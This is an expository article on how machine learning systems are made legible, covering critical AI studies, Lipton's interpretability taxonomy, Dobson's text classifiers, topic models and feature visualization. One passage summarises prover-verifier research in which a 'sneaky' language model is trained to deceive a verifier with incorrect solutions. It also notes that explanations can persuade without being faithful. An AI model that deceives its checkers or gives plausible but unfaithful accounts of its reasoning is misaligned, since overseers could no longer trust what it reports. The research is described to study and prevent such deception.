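# Legibility and Interpretability of Machine Learning Systems in Critical AI Studies

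## What it means to make a learned system legible

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on data rather than rules written by hand. Spam filters, image generators and chatbots are learned systems. The builders of a spam filter can print out every number in it and still be unable to explain, in ordinary words, why a particular email ended up in the junk folder. Legibility is how far a person can read such a system as meaningful, whether in its outputs, its inner workings, its history or its makers.

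Two bodies of research deal with this problem. Technical interpretability is the part of computer science that explains how a model (the trained program) behaves from its inputs, parameters or internal states. Critical AI studies is the humanities and social research that examines AI systems as historical, cultural and political objects. Both try to understand the same systems, but they often use the same terms to mean different things.

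### How a network learns

Most current learned systems are neural networks, which consist of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function. The result for a given input is the unit's activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, but three are enough to show how training works.

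Take a spam filter with a single unit. Its inputs are x₁, the number of times the word "free" occurs in an email, and x₂, the number of times "meeting" occurs. Its output is

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as an estimated probability of spam. Suppose that w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is −1 and b is 0. An email with "free" twice and "meeting" once gives a total of 0 and a p of 0.5. A person has labelled this email as spam, so the right answer, y, is 1. Training now shifts each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

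new wᵢ = wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ

The constant η sets the size of the step. With η at 0.1, w₁ becomes 0.6, w₂ becomes −0.95, and the bias, whose input is always 1, becomes 0.05. The same email now scores about 0.57. After training on many thousands of labelled emails, the filter is usually good enough to use.

The weight for "meeting" also moved towards spam, although the word may have been irrelevant. The rule takes into account only that the word was in the email. Such accidental associations mostly cancel out over many emails, but they remain where the data contain them systematically. In *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, an interview about their research group at the University of California, Offert and Raley cite a famous classifier that was meant to detect cows but fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. It had learned to detect an object in front of a green pasture.

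Larger networks arrange their units in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A generalised form of the same rule adjusts all the weights, using calculus to work backwards from the output. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle layers will respond to.

Words and pictures have to become numbers before a network can process them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, an image or some other object inside a model. These numbers serve as coordinates, so each word is a point in a vector space, usually with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where one can measure the distance between points. Training moves the points, and words that occur in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "nurse", tend to end up near each other.

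A language model is a network whose basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in existing text. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "For a small flat the best pet is a", a model might give "cat" 60 per cent, "hamster" 25 per cent and all other tokens the remaining 15 per cent. To produce an answer, the software around the model typically draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore produce "cat" in one run and "hamster" in another, and the two answers then diverge because every later token depends on the earlier ones. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. At the lowest temperature, the software always takes the most probable token.

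Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) open *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* with a problem for critics. If ChatGPT gives a wrong answer and then a different answer to the same prompt, it is unclear whether the critic's first verdict was mistaken, and whether it concerned the chatbot, the model behind it or the training data. They add that companies constantly test variants of their products on users, so the second answer may not even come from the same system.

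### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons why people cannot tell how learned systems work. The distinction is useful mainly because each reason calls for a different remedy.

One obstacle to legibility is secrecy, where a company or a state keeps the workings of its system to itself. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression, which uses the same arithmetic as the one-unit spam filter. It gives interpretability as a reason for the choice, as Lipton (2016) noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The mathematics is simple, but borrowers still do not get to see the exact formula.

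Lack of technical skill can also make a system illegible. If a government published the code of a program that scores benefit claims, a claimant who cannot read code would be no better off, nor would most caseworkers.

The last kind of opacity comes from the scale and form of learned models, and it remains even when the code is public and the reader is an expert. Burrell's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would explain that a digit is an 8 by pointing to its two loops, but the network's hidden units do not divide the task that way. Recognition depends on many weights together, so a reader who inspects them one at a time will not find one that detects loops.

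Disclosure helps when a system is opaque because of secrecy, and teaching helps when people lack the skill to understand it, but neither helps much with Burrell's digit network. Most technical interpretability starts from cases like that one. In everyday talk, people call all of these cases a "black box", meaning a system known only by its inputs and outputs, though Offert and Dhaliwal dispute that the metaphor suits AI models at all.

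### Three uses of "legibility"

In political science, the term "legibility" is associated with James C. Scott, who used it in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) for states' efforts to arrange their populations in ways that simplified taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) restates the argument with the example of a small road in Connecticut. Residents of Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, while residents of Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names tell residents what they need to know, but several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher can't rely on the name. The road is therefore Route 77 on state maps.

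The local names were legible to locals, but Scott describes legibility to an outside official, who has to identify roads and people in many places by one standard scheme. Surnames developed in a similar way. In Florence's 1427 census, one third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with one fifth in secondary towns and one tenth in the countryside, where state officials had the least presence.

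Scott also argues that reading things in this way changes them. France once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, as a stand-in for size, so peasants built houses with fewer openings, which harmed their health for more than a century. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first described forests by their timber yield alone, then planted forests to fit that description, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields were good for nearly a century, but then the soil became depleted because it had depended on everything the foresters left out of their count. Scott thought that large firms simplify in the same way as states, except that firms' simplifications have to be profitable.

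In this account, learned systems are usually the official's tools. A credit score makes a borrower legible to a bank, even if no one at the bank can understand the model that computes it.

Scholars in the humanities who ask for a legible AI system tend to want one that the public can read, above all the people whose data went into it. Raley and Rhee (2023), in *Critical AI*, begin with Anna Ridler's artwork *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018). Ridler photographed thousands of tulips over three months in the Netherlands, labelled each print by hand ("dead", "some stripes") and hung them in a grid. The photographs were also the training data for her next work, *Mosaic Virus*, which generates images of tulips that never existed using a pair of networks, one that produces pictures and one that classifies them as real or generated. Visitors to *Myriad* can see that a training set consists of choices somebody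 made, and how much labour they took. Raley and Rhee contrast this with ImageNet, the large image database behind much of the progress in computer vision, which was labelled by anonymous online workers. They also draw on Stephanie Dinkins, who trained a conversational artwork on oral histories from three women in her family, for the related demand that the collection and use of data be legible to the communities the data describe.

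Engineers have recently used "legibility" in a narrower sense, to describe a model's answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) defines an output as legible to humans if people accept it when it is correct and are not fooled by similar-looking incorrect outputs. The definition requires completeness, meaning that a helpful "prover" produces correct solutions and a "verifier" accepts them. It also requires soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover trying to deceive it. The researchers trained language models in both roles on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They alternated between training the verifier and training the prover, which was instructed to be either helpful or sneaky and received a reward that combined the solution's correctness with the verifier's acceptance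 of it.

This made the answers easier to check but less often right than those of a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes to avoid it by training two models. The solver learns only to be correct. The translator then learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a less capable system can check, while keeping the answer. Legibility in this sense requires only that the solution can be checked, so a translated proof may bear no resemblance to the computation that produced the answer. That hardly matters for a mathematics problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from, but it matters a great deal for a decision about bail or a loan.

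A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A visitor can inspect every tulip in Ridler's data set without knowing what any unit in her networks does. A model's arithmetic may be easy to check line by line even if its maker has not disclosed the text it was trained on.

### Interpretability and explanation

Technical researchers usually use the word interpretability, and its meaning was unsettled for a long time. In 2016, Lipton complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He started by asking why people want interpretability. The standard way to score a classifier uses only its predictions and the correct labels, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. For example, a program that sorts job applications should choose productive people and also be ethical and legal, but nobody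 knows how to write ethics and legality into a training formula.

He then sorted the proposals into two families. The first is transparency, an understanding of how the model works. Lipton described three levels of it and noted that humans have none of them. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The one-unit spam filter is simulatable and GPT-3 is not, but Lipton observed that size matters more than the type of model, since a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Even simple models can fall short of this. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age,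 infancy and weak immunity, so the weight can't be interpreted on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single solution, but Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

The second family is post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. A researcher can list the training cases whose activations are closest to those of a new case, much as a doctor cites similar patients. A saliency map marks the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive, although shifting the image by a single pixel may produce a very different map. A researcher can also train a second model to explain the first one's decisions in words. Lipton described one such project, in which the second model learned from human game players' explanations.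 Its explanations could sound plausible without accurately describing how the first model made its decisions.

That last case worried him most. If developers tune explanations until users find them satisfying, the explanations may still mislead. He pointed to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often concealed racial or gender discrimination. The warning applies mainly to explainable AI, or XAI, the older and broader technical field that produces explanations of model decisions, often after the fact and for users. Users' approval is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

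Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of technical interpretability that looks for the internal causes of what a network does. It does not fit neatly into either of Lipton's families, a division he allowed was not absolute. Like post-hoc explanation, it begins after training, but its aim is close to decomposability, since it tries to find parts inside the network that have a meaning and help produce its output. Its characteristic test is intervention, in which researchers alter an activation, run the network again and check whether the output changes as their account predicts. This test is stricter than a user's approval, because an account of a unit can be plausible and still fail it.

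Single units are a poor way to divide up a network. Offert and Raley describe what image models learn as "entangled", because the same unit does many different jobs. Researchers therefore often use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for features instead, which are patterns in a network's activations that they treat as parts and usually name. Naming a feature already requires the researcher to judge what the pattern means.

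### Critical AI studies

Humanities scholars are used to making that kind of judgement, as Raley and Rhee claim. Their essay introduced a 2023 special issue of the journal *American Literature* and describes critical AI in its subtitle as "a field in formation". They distinguish "artificial intelligence", the term used in headlines and marketing, from "machine learning", the underlying set of techniques, but keep the first term as shorthand for an arrangement of technology, practice and ideology. They argue that scholars studying this arrangement need to be able to read code, analyse AI's relation to capital and to a new managerial class, and know the history of neural networks and related fields, from cybernetics to computer graphics.

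They close with five lines of inquiry. Four are recognisably humanistic: the history of AI, the category of the human, how AI classifies and produces knowledge, and its rhetoric and aesthetics. The fifth is interpretability and explainability, for which they give two examples. In a documentary about AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, its developers cannot say why it made a certain move. In the other example, an acclaimed schoolteacher lost her job through an automated decision that nobody could explain. They call on literary scholars to bring interpretation in machine learning into line with hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpreting texts and other meaningful things. The invitation is attractive, but it leaves open how hermeneutics would accommodate a test that literary scholars do not use on poems, which is to change a word of the input and run the system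 again.

Raley is harder on the field in her interview with Offert, where the two say that critical AI has settled on variations of "speculative close reading". Close reading is the detailed interpretation of one work, with attention to its form, wording and context. Offert and Raley complain that critics apply it to the public talk about AI rather than to the models. They would prefer a "critical machine learning studies" that examines a specific model at one moment, because a finding about a model may become obsolete as soon as its makers scale it up. They concede that general talk about "AI" lets more people take part in the conversation, which matters for policy.

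Bajohr (2025) maps the field more systematically in *Surface Reading LLMs*. He distinguishes three knowledge interests in the study of machine learning and warns that they blur into one another. Epistemology concerns what the systems can and cannot do as knowers, including whether a language model understands anything and who is responsible for what it writes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing sceptic of AI, belongs here. Epistēmē, used in the manner of Michel Foucault, concerns the historical assumptions built into the systems, often unnoticed by their designers, such as the idea that human experience can be turned into quantities. Bajohr lists N. Katherine Hayles and Matteo Pasquinelli among its scholars, and takes its motto from Philip Agre, who proposed a "critical technical practice" and held that AI is "philosophy underneath". Epistemics is the practical and material study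 of particular systems in use, including their data sets, training procedures, labour, energy and ownership. Kate Crawford and Ruha Benjamin work in this area, as do Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who combine criticism with measurements of how the systems perform.

Bajohr places most of critical AI studies under epistemics, where the field comes closest to the engineers. He reports that its scholars disagree about how far to adopt empirical techniques, how closely to discuss particular architectures, and whether technical involvement makes them complicit in an industry they distrust. They have also begun to ask who their criticism is for. He thinks it too often tells readers who already believe technology serves power that AI does too. He objects that scholars pursuing any of the three interests look for something hidden beneath the surface, whether a cognitive capacity, a buried assumption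 or an exploited worker, and so neglect the text that people actually meet when they use a language model. The objection has some force, but readers will not learn from the text alone who labelled the data.

A medical case that Lipton takes from Rich Caruana and colleagues shows how much these differences matter in practice. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

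An engineer in this case examines how much asthma contributes to the predicted risk, and can check this against more patients or change the input and see how the prediction changes. These checks don't explain why the patients survived, which was due to the hospital's routines. A critic would be more likely to start with those routines, asking how the records came about and who proposed using them for triage. The critic would support the account with documents, interviews and comparisons with other institutions, but this evidence could not establish that the model had learned the pattern.

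The engineer would write for other developers and perhaps the doctors, while the critic would write for scholars and a wider public. A patient who wanted to challenge the decision would need something from both. Lipton found in 2016 that little published work on interpretability dealt with contesting a decision, and according to Bajohr, the critics have not yet settled who their readers are.

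## Text classifiers and topic models in literary study

In computational literary study, critics often build their own models. A scholar who trains a model to tell ballads from prayers also has to defend a claim about ballads, usually to colleagues who know the poems well but have never trained a model. These colleagues can dispute the claim only if they can see which features of the texts the model used.

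James Dobson (2021), in *Interpretable Outputs*, separates explanation from interpretation to work out what literary scholars need to see. An explanation accounts for how a result came about, and it can leave the ambiguities in the data unaddressed. Interpretation begins with those ambiguities, and literary scholars judge it by whether the evidence makes it plausible to readers who share certain norms. They therefore need to see the evidence itself, including outliers and apparent noise, and an accuracy score doesn't show it. Dobson allows that some critics use algorithms playfully, transforming a poem to see what turns up, and that nobody can prove such a reading wrong. Scholars who make empirical claims about genres or periods don't have that freedom.

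His cases come from scikit-learn, a widely used software library for machine learning. They follow a typical project from preparing the texts to topic modelling and classification.

### Turning texts into counts

A literary study that uses text classifiers or topic models usually starts with a document-term matrix, a table with one row for each text and one column for each word. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the text, so the table does not record word order. Before the program fills in the table, someone has to decide which very common or very rare words to leave out, and whether to standardise accents and spelling.

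An invented classifier shows how much this can matter. It estimates whether a poem is old from only two words. "Thee" has a weight of +1.2, "train" has a weight of −0.9, and there is no constant term. A poem with "thee" twice and "train" once gets a score of

(2 × 1.2) + (1 × −0.9) = 1.5

which the σ function from the spam filter turns into a probability of about 0.82. Now suppose that the scholar's software modernises the spelling first and replaces "thee" with "you", a word for which the classifier has no weight. The score falls to −0.9 and the probability to about 0.29, so the same poem now counts as new. Anyone can read the two weights, which are the same in both runs, but they contain no trace of the step that decided the result.

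Other choices at this stage determine whether anyone can read the weights. Scikit-learn has two tools for building the table. CountVectorizer keeps a list of the vocabulary, so a scholar who finds that a column matters can look up its word. HashingVectorizer saves memory by using a fixed formula to turn each word into a column number, and it keeps no list. Two words may end up in the same column, though this is rare with enough columns, such as 2¹⁸ (262,144), according to the library's documentation.

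Dobson considers the missing list the greater problem. A scholar could publish a hashed model in full and satisfy every demand for openness, and readers would still not know which words it relied on. Readers who have the texts can find out by running the words through the formula again and seeing where they land, but scholars who work on books in copyright may be able to share only the table.

### Topics without numbers

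A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. The most popular method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. The scholar chooses the number of topics, and the algorithm searches for the topics and mixtures that best fit the word counts in the texts. The algorithm doesn't need labeled texts, and it doesn't name the topics it finds.

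The computer scientist David Blei popularised topic modelling among humanists with a review article in 2012. His example was a model with 100 topics, trained on 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. He listed the most frequent words of several topics in order and gave each list a heading. The list he called "Genetics" begins with "human", "genome", "dna" and "genetic".

Dobson objects that Blei printed the words without their values, not that the heading is wrong. "Human" might account for 30 per cent of the topic, or for 2 per cent with a dozen other words close behind, and a sensible reader would interpret the list differently in each case. The headings also involve a judgement that Blei did not explain. For "Evolution", "Disease" and "Computers" he used the first word on the list or its plural, but "Genetics" comes from the fourth.

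This is mainly a fault of presentation, because scikit-learn stores an estimate of how many times the algorithm assigned each word to each topic. A display method called Termite can also show the words in the passages they came from, if it has the full texts.

Having the numbers would not resolve every objection. The literary scholar Nan Da, whose 2019 critique of computational literary studies helped start much of the later argument, called topic modelling "extremely sensitive" to the choice of parameters and "fairly unstable". If a topic would have disappeared with 90 topics instead of 100, knowing the exact values for its words does not help much. A scholar who wants to base an argument on one topic would have to run the model with several settings and show that the topic still appears.

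### Two classifiers and a stray word

For classification, Dobson used transcriptions from Early English Books Online, a collection of early printed books, with passages tagged as ballads, prayers or songs. He trained two standard algorithms on the same word counts and tested both on 2,000 other passages. A support vector machine (SVM) gives each word a weight, much like the spam filter, and places the boundary between categories as far as it can from the nearest training texts. Naïve Bayes estimates how often each word appears in each category. It then picks the category that makes the words of a new passage most probable, allowing for how common that category is.

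| | SVM | Naïve Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 passages | 92.3% | 94% |
| Share of the ballads it found | 41% | 58% |
| Share of its "ballad" labels that were right | 80% | 66% |
| Top words for ballads | pdf, page, ballad, tune | did, thy, thou, so |
| Top words for prayers | amen, prayer, iesu, spirit | thy, thou, thee, lord |
| Top words for songs | song, ij, repeat, psalme | la, thy, repeat, thou |

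The overall accuracy is misleading because only 116 of the test passages were ballads. A program that got every prayer and song right but recognised no ballads would have scored 94.2 per cent, about the same as Naïve Bayes.

The SVM's strongest evidence for a ballad was the word "pdf". Dobson had mistakenly left in the text comments that marked the pages of the scans, such as "PDF PAGE 1". The word occurred 382 times in the training data, mostly in ballads, so the SVM gave it a high weight. The cow classifier that relied on the pasture made the same kind of error. Dobson could trace the problem because he had used CountVectorizer, which let him look up the column for "pdf" and count its occurrences in each category. With a hashed table, he would have had an accuracy of 92.3 per cent and known that one column was important, but not which word it stood for.

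He does not report a second run without the comments, so it is hard to tell how much they affected the result. He writes that Naïve Bayes is worse at classifying ballads and suggests that "pdf" and "page" may play a smaller role in it. His figures are more mixed, since Naïve Bayes found more of the ballads but also mislabeled more passages as ballads.

The SVM and Naïve Bayes lists of top words differ partly because they rank words by different measures. An SVM weight measures how strongly a word pushes a passage towards a category. The Naïve Bayes values are logarithms of a word's frequency within a category, so common words come near the top of every list. The value for "thy" is −3.224 in prayers and −5.467 in ballads, which means that it makes up about 4 per cent of the words in prayers and 0.4 per cent in ballads. Its presence therefore counts strongly towards "prayer". "Great" is also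 on all three lists, but it makes up between 0.18 and 0.27 per cent of the words in each category, so it hardly affects the decision. Dobson treats a value closer to zero as more important to the classification, but this is true only if the word is rarer in the other categories.

### What readable weights leave open

Dobson recommends that humanists choose an algorithm as much for its readable features as for its accuracy. He points out that even a simple method can do badly on readability. The k-nearest neighbours algorithm, for example, labels a passage according to the training passages most similar to it, but doesn't readily show what makes them similar to it.

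He also asks what it means if two algorithms separate the same categories by different words, and admits that the question has no straightforward answer. One approach is to consider two claims separately. Both algorithms tell prayers from songs with few mistakes, which is good evidence that prayers and songs differ in vocabulary. It is much weaker evidence that any particular word makes the difference, because many words occur together and an algorithm may give most of the weight to any one of them.

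The words also need interpreting. The SVM's top word for songs is "song", with a weight of 7.892. Lower-ranked words include "repeat", "chorus", "bassvs", "cantvs" and "tenor", the last three of which name voice parts in printed music. Unlike "pdf", these words belong to the books, but they suggest that the program recognised songs partly by the headings and instructions that printers put around them. An essay on the language of early modern song could not rely on such evidence, and noticing the problem takes some knowledge of old printed music.

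Spelling raises a similar difficulty. "Unto" and "vnto" have separate weights for prayers, as do "jesus" and "iesu", so the program may partly be sorting the passages by date or printer. Modernising the texts would merge these columns, but it would also remove variation that a historian of the language might want to study. Dobson takes up Katie Rawson and Trevor Muñoz's argument against data cleaning, which they call a "diversity-hiding trick", but the old-poem classifier suggests that leaving the texts alone has consequences too. If half the poems in a collection come from modernised editions, how often "thee" appears depends partly on the editors' changes.

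A readable model makes a defensible interpretation much easier to reach, but it is not enough on its own. Scholars also have to describe how they prepared the texts, repeat the analysis with other reasonable preparations, and reread the passages, especially those the program got wrong. Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So chose Naïve Bayes for their study of English-language haiku partly because it let them see why it misclassified certain poems.

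### Reading deep networks

*On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks* (Dobson, 2023) discusses Transformers, the type of network behind BERT, the GPT series and most other language models. A Transformer computes a new embedding for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, rather than giving the word a single weight, so the "train" of a dress and the "train" at a station get different embeddings. It does this partly through attention heads, components that relate the words of a passage to one another. The basic GPT-2 model has 144 of them, and researchers are unsure what each contributes.

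Dobson nevertheless thinks that humanists can read such networks, and he collects methods for doing so. A critic can examine the training data, if the makers have released them, or compare the embeddings of one word in different passages. The critic can also test the network on borderline cases, or switch off parts of it and see what changes. None of these methods is complete, and Dobson concedes that the work involves guesswork. But he opposes those who declare deep networks beyond human understanding, because he thinks this lets others claim unchallenged that the models simply capture reality.

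One of Dobson's methods uses the word-count classifier again. A scholar can have a large network label a few thousand passages, train an SVM on those labels, and read the SVM's weights. Dobson notes that this second model only models the output of the first. Suppose the passages are poems, and the SVM agrees with the network on 95 per cent of them and gives "thee" a high weight. That weight doesn't show whether the network relied on "thee" or on subjects that happened to occur in the same poems.

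Dobson also argues that talk of black boxes is "historically contingent". The term covers both secrecy and complexity, which Burrell distinguishes. Dobson notes that it suits companies because it plays down their part in building and training the system. He expects the label to disappear as researchers develop better ways to examine a given kind of model, although the model may be obsolete by then.

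This seems likely for complexity. The AI pioneer John McCarthy made the same complaint about earlier systems in 1974, when he objected that researchers published their chess programs' tournament scores without explaining why a program had missed the right move. The argument is weaker for secrecy, since better methods of analysis are little use to someone who can't access the model. As Dobson says, much of what researchers know about Transformers comes from smaller and relatively open models such as BERT and GPT-2.

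He advises weighing any improvement in performance against the loss of interpretability and perhaps of reproducibility. How much that loss matters depends on the project. A scholar who wants to find forgotten ballads in a large archive, and who will read every text the model selects, can accept an opaque model, but one who wants to argue about what makes a text a ballad would lose much more by using it.

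### Explanations and the people who receive them

Literary scholars expect evidence from one another, but *The Explainability Turn* (Berry, 2023) deals with people subject to the decisions of models they never chose to use. Berry starts from the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR. One of its recitals, a non-binding note on how to read the law, mentions a right to challenge an automated decision and obtain an explanation of it. Legal scholars dispute whether the GDPR creates such a right or only a more limited right to be informed. Berry thinks it has in any case created a public expectation, which he calls a "social right to explanation".

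Berry then distinguishes between an explanation as a product, information that someone can hand over, and as the act of explaining something to a particular person at a particular time. The law is mostly concerned with the product. Companies therefore have reason to look for an explanation that gives them legal cover and is simple enough to present, and Berry warns that it may end up persuasive rather than transparent. He wants the humanities to contribute a richer standard, "understandability", which would go beyond technical descriptions of causes. But he describes his argument as largely speculative and doesn't explain how to test whether a system meets the standard.

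The distinction between product and act is more useful for literary study than the proposed standard. A table of weights is a product, and a scholar can publish it without convincing anybody. The essay built on the table is closer to an act of explaining, because its readers can reply, perhaps to point out that "cantvs" is a voice part. A borrower or benefit claimant who receives an automated decision rarely has such a conversation. Berry hopes that explainability will help people contest these systems, and connects explainability with "tool criticism", the study of how a research tool shapes its results, which Dobson also recommends.

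### Repeating the work with a language model

Another way to defend a computational reading is to let other people repeat it. Thorsten Ries, Karina van Dalen-Oskam and Fabian Offert devoted a special issue of the *International Journal of Digital Humanities* to this subject and introduced it in 2023 with the editorial *Reproducibility and explainability in digital humanities*. The issue included Dobson's essay on deep networks. According to AI Forensics, a research project in which Offert takes part, the issue started from the premise that many digital methods in the humanities are not reproducible and many models' predictions are not explainable. The field also lacked documentation standards and a culture of "understanding by reproducing".

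The two aims are easy to confuse. Anyone who reran Dobson's SVM on the same files with the same settings would get "pdf" as the top word again, so a result can be reproducible and still rest on a mistake. Access to the files and code at least gives other people a chance to find the mistake. They serve the same purpose as footnotes, which historians have long considered essential for testing one another's research, as *Reproducibility, verifiability, and computational historical research* points out. Illmer (2025), in *Works on My Machine*, checked whether the papers from a 2024 conference on computational humanities offered their source code and listed the other software it needed. Most did not offer the code.

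Large language models make analyses harder to repeat. Rebecca Sutton Koeser and Miguel Escobar Varela, guest editors of a Cambridge University Press journal issue, give several reasons in their call for papers, which has a deadline of May 2026. They cite random sampling, and add that the choice of settings and small differences in the input can also change the output.

When a scholar asks a language model to sort poems into old and new, the wording of the prompt becomes part of the preparation. "Is this poem old?" and "Did the poet write this before 1800?" may produce different labels, much as modernising "thee" changed the labels from the word-count classifier. Unlike with that classifier, the scholar has no word weights to consult afterwards. If the model runs on a company's servers, the scholar may also be unable to use the same version a year later.

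If the model answers "old" in seven runs out of ten, the 70 per cent figure only describes how much its answers vary with this prompt and these settings. It is not the probability that the poem is old. At the lowest temperature, the model might answer "old" every time and still be wrong.

The poem may also already be in a language model's training data. Dobson cites research that appeared to identify books in models' training data by having the models fill in missing words. If a model was trained on a famous sonnet along with its date and a century of criticism, a correct label may have little to do with the sonnet's language. A classifier trained from scratch only on texts the scholar chose doesn't have this problem, provided that the test poems are not among them.

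Scholars can record the model, prompt and settings, try several wordings, repeat the runs, and compare the labels with those of human readers on a sample that includes obscure poems. Dobson suggests ordinary statistical tests for comparing repeated classifications. Such checks may be enough if scholars only use the model to sort an archive. They don't show what the labels depended on, so a claim about style would still need evidence from the poems.

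The Cambridge University Press call also raises the question of whether reproducibility is even desirable in fields dominated by "sophisticated disagreements". Reproducibility seems more desirable for the evidence than for the conclusions. The SVM's list for ballads includes "pope", "popery" and "monsters". Scholars may never agree on how to interpret these words, but they should be able to check that the words come from the ballads and not from the software.

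## Pictures of what an image network responds to

Dobson could trace his classifier's mistake to the word "pdf" because the column was labeled with that word. The inner units of an image network have no such labels, because its inputs are the brightness values of pixels. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can use feature visualization, which generates a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Many of these pictures seem to show fur, eyes or curved lines, and humanities scholars have studied them as images in their own right.

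### From noise to a picture

Most of this research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN moves small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. With suitable weights, the sum is large wherever a light area borders a dark one, so the filter detects edges. A filter's results at all positions form a channel, which researchers often treat as one unit. Filters in later layers take the channels of earlier layers as input, and some of them respond to textures or parts of objects.

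In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with an image of random noise. They run the network on it and measure the activation of the unit they have chosen. They then use calculus to find, for every pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the activation. They change all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat the process many times. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

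Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already written the goal as a formula. They look for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the network's score for a class such as "cat" and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The constant λ sets how heavily extreme pixel values count against the image. For a unit in the middle of the network, its activation takes the place of the class score.

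The choice of penalty can change the picture even when the unit stays the same. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values x₁ and x₂, and the unit's activation is 4x₁ + x₂. Without a penalty there is no best image, because brighter pixels always raise the activation. If the researcher subtracts x₁² + x₂² from the activation, the best image has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, a bright pixel next to a dim one. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so the researcher may also subtract (x₁ − x₂)². The best image then has x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 1. This second penalty reduces the difference between the pixels by two thirds and lowers the activation from 8.5 to 7.

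Real networks need constraints of this kind, known as regularization. When researchers maximise the activation alone, they get noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but can't be interpreted by people. Olah and colleagues order the constraints by strength. A fairly mild one is to blur the image at every step, which removes real edges along with the noise. Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes remain. A much stronger constraint is to train a second network on real images so that it generates realistic ones, and to search only among those for an image that activates the unit. This produces the images that look most like photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that one may no longer know which details come from the network under study and which from the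 generator.

For a critic, this means that part of what makes such a picture legible comes from the method. Someone who recognises a dog's eye in the picture can't tell from the picture alone how much of the eye is due to the constraint.

A single picture can also be misleading. Olah and colleagues examined a unit that seemed at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures together and rewarded differences between them. Some of the pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, an example of the entanglement that Offert and Raley describe.

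### Perceptual bias

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, describes regularization as a "pre-interpretation", because it settles part of what a picture can mean before anyone looks at it. His main example is Gabriel Goh's experiment with open_nsfw, a network Yahoo built to detect pornography. Goh generated images that ranged from most to least pornographic by the network's scores. The least pornographic ones showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Yahoo had released the model without its training data, but Goh thought it had most likely used such scenes as negative examples. The network had learned a very specific version of "suitable for work", a concept with no obvious picture. Offert recommends using many images rather than one to represent the inside of a network.

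He and Peter Bell developed the argument in *Perceptual Bias and Technical Metapictures* (2021). They write that most criticism of machine vision concerns dataset bias, meaning faults in the training images and their labels. A prominent example is *Excavating AI* by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, which attacked ImageNet for categories such as "terrorist". ImageNet took its categories from a lexical database. Such a word does little harm there, but it becomes a political judgement when someone uses it to label photographs of people. After a public outcry, the ImageNet team removed these categories.

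Offert and Bell agree with this criticism but consider it incomplete, since better photographs would not change how a network represents them. They call this the network's perceptual topology, the set of inductive biases that determine how it can represent the visual world. An inductive bias is a general assumption that a learning system applies to new data. Perceptual bias is the difference between how people reasonably expect the system to represent images and how it actually does.

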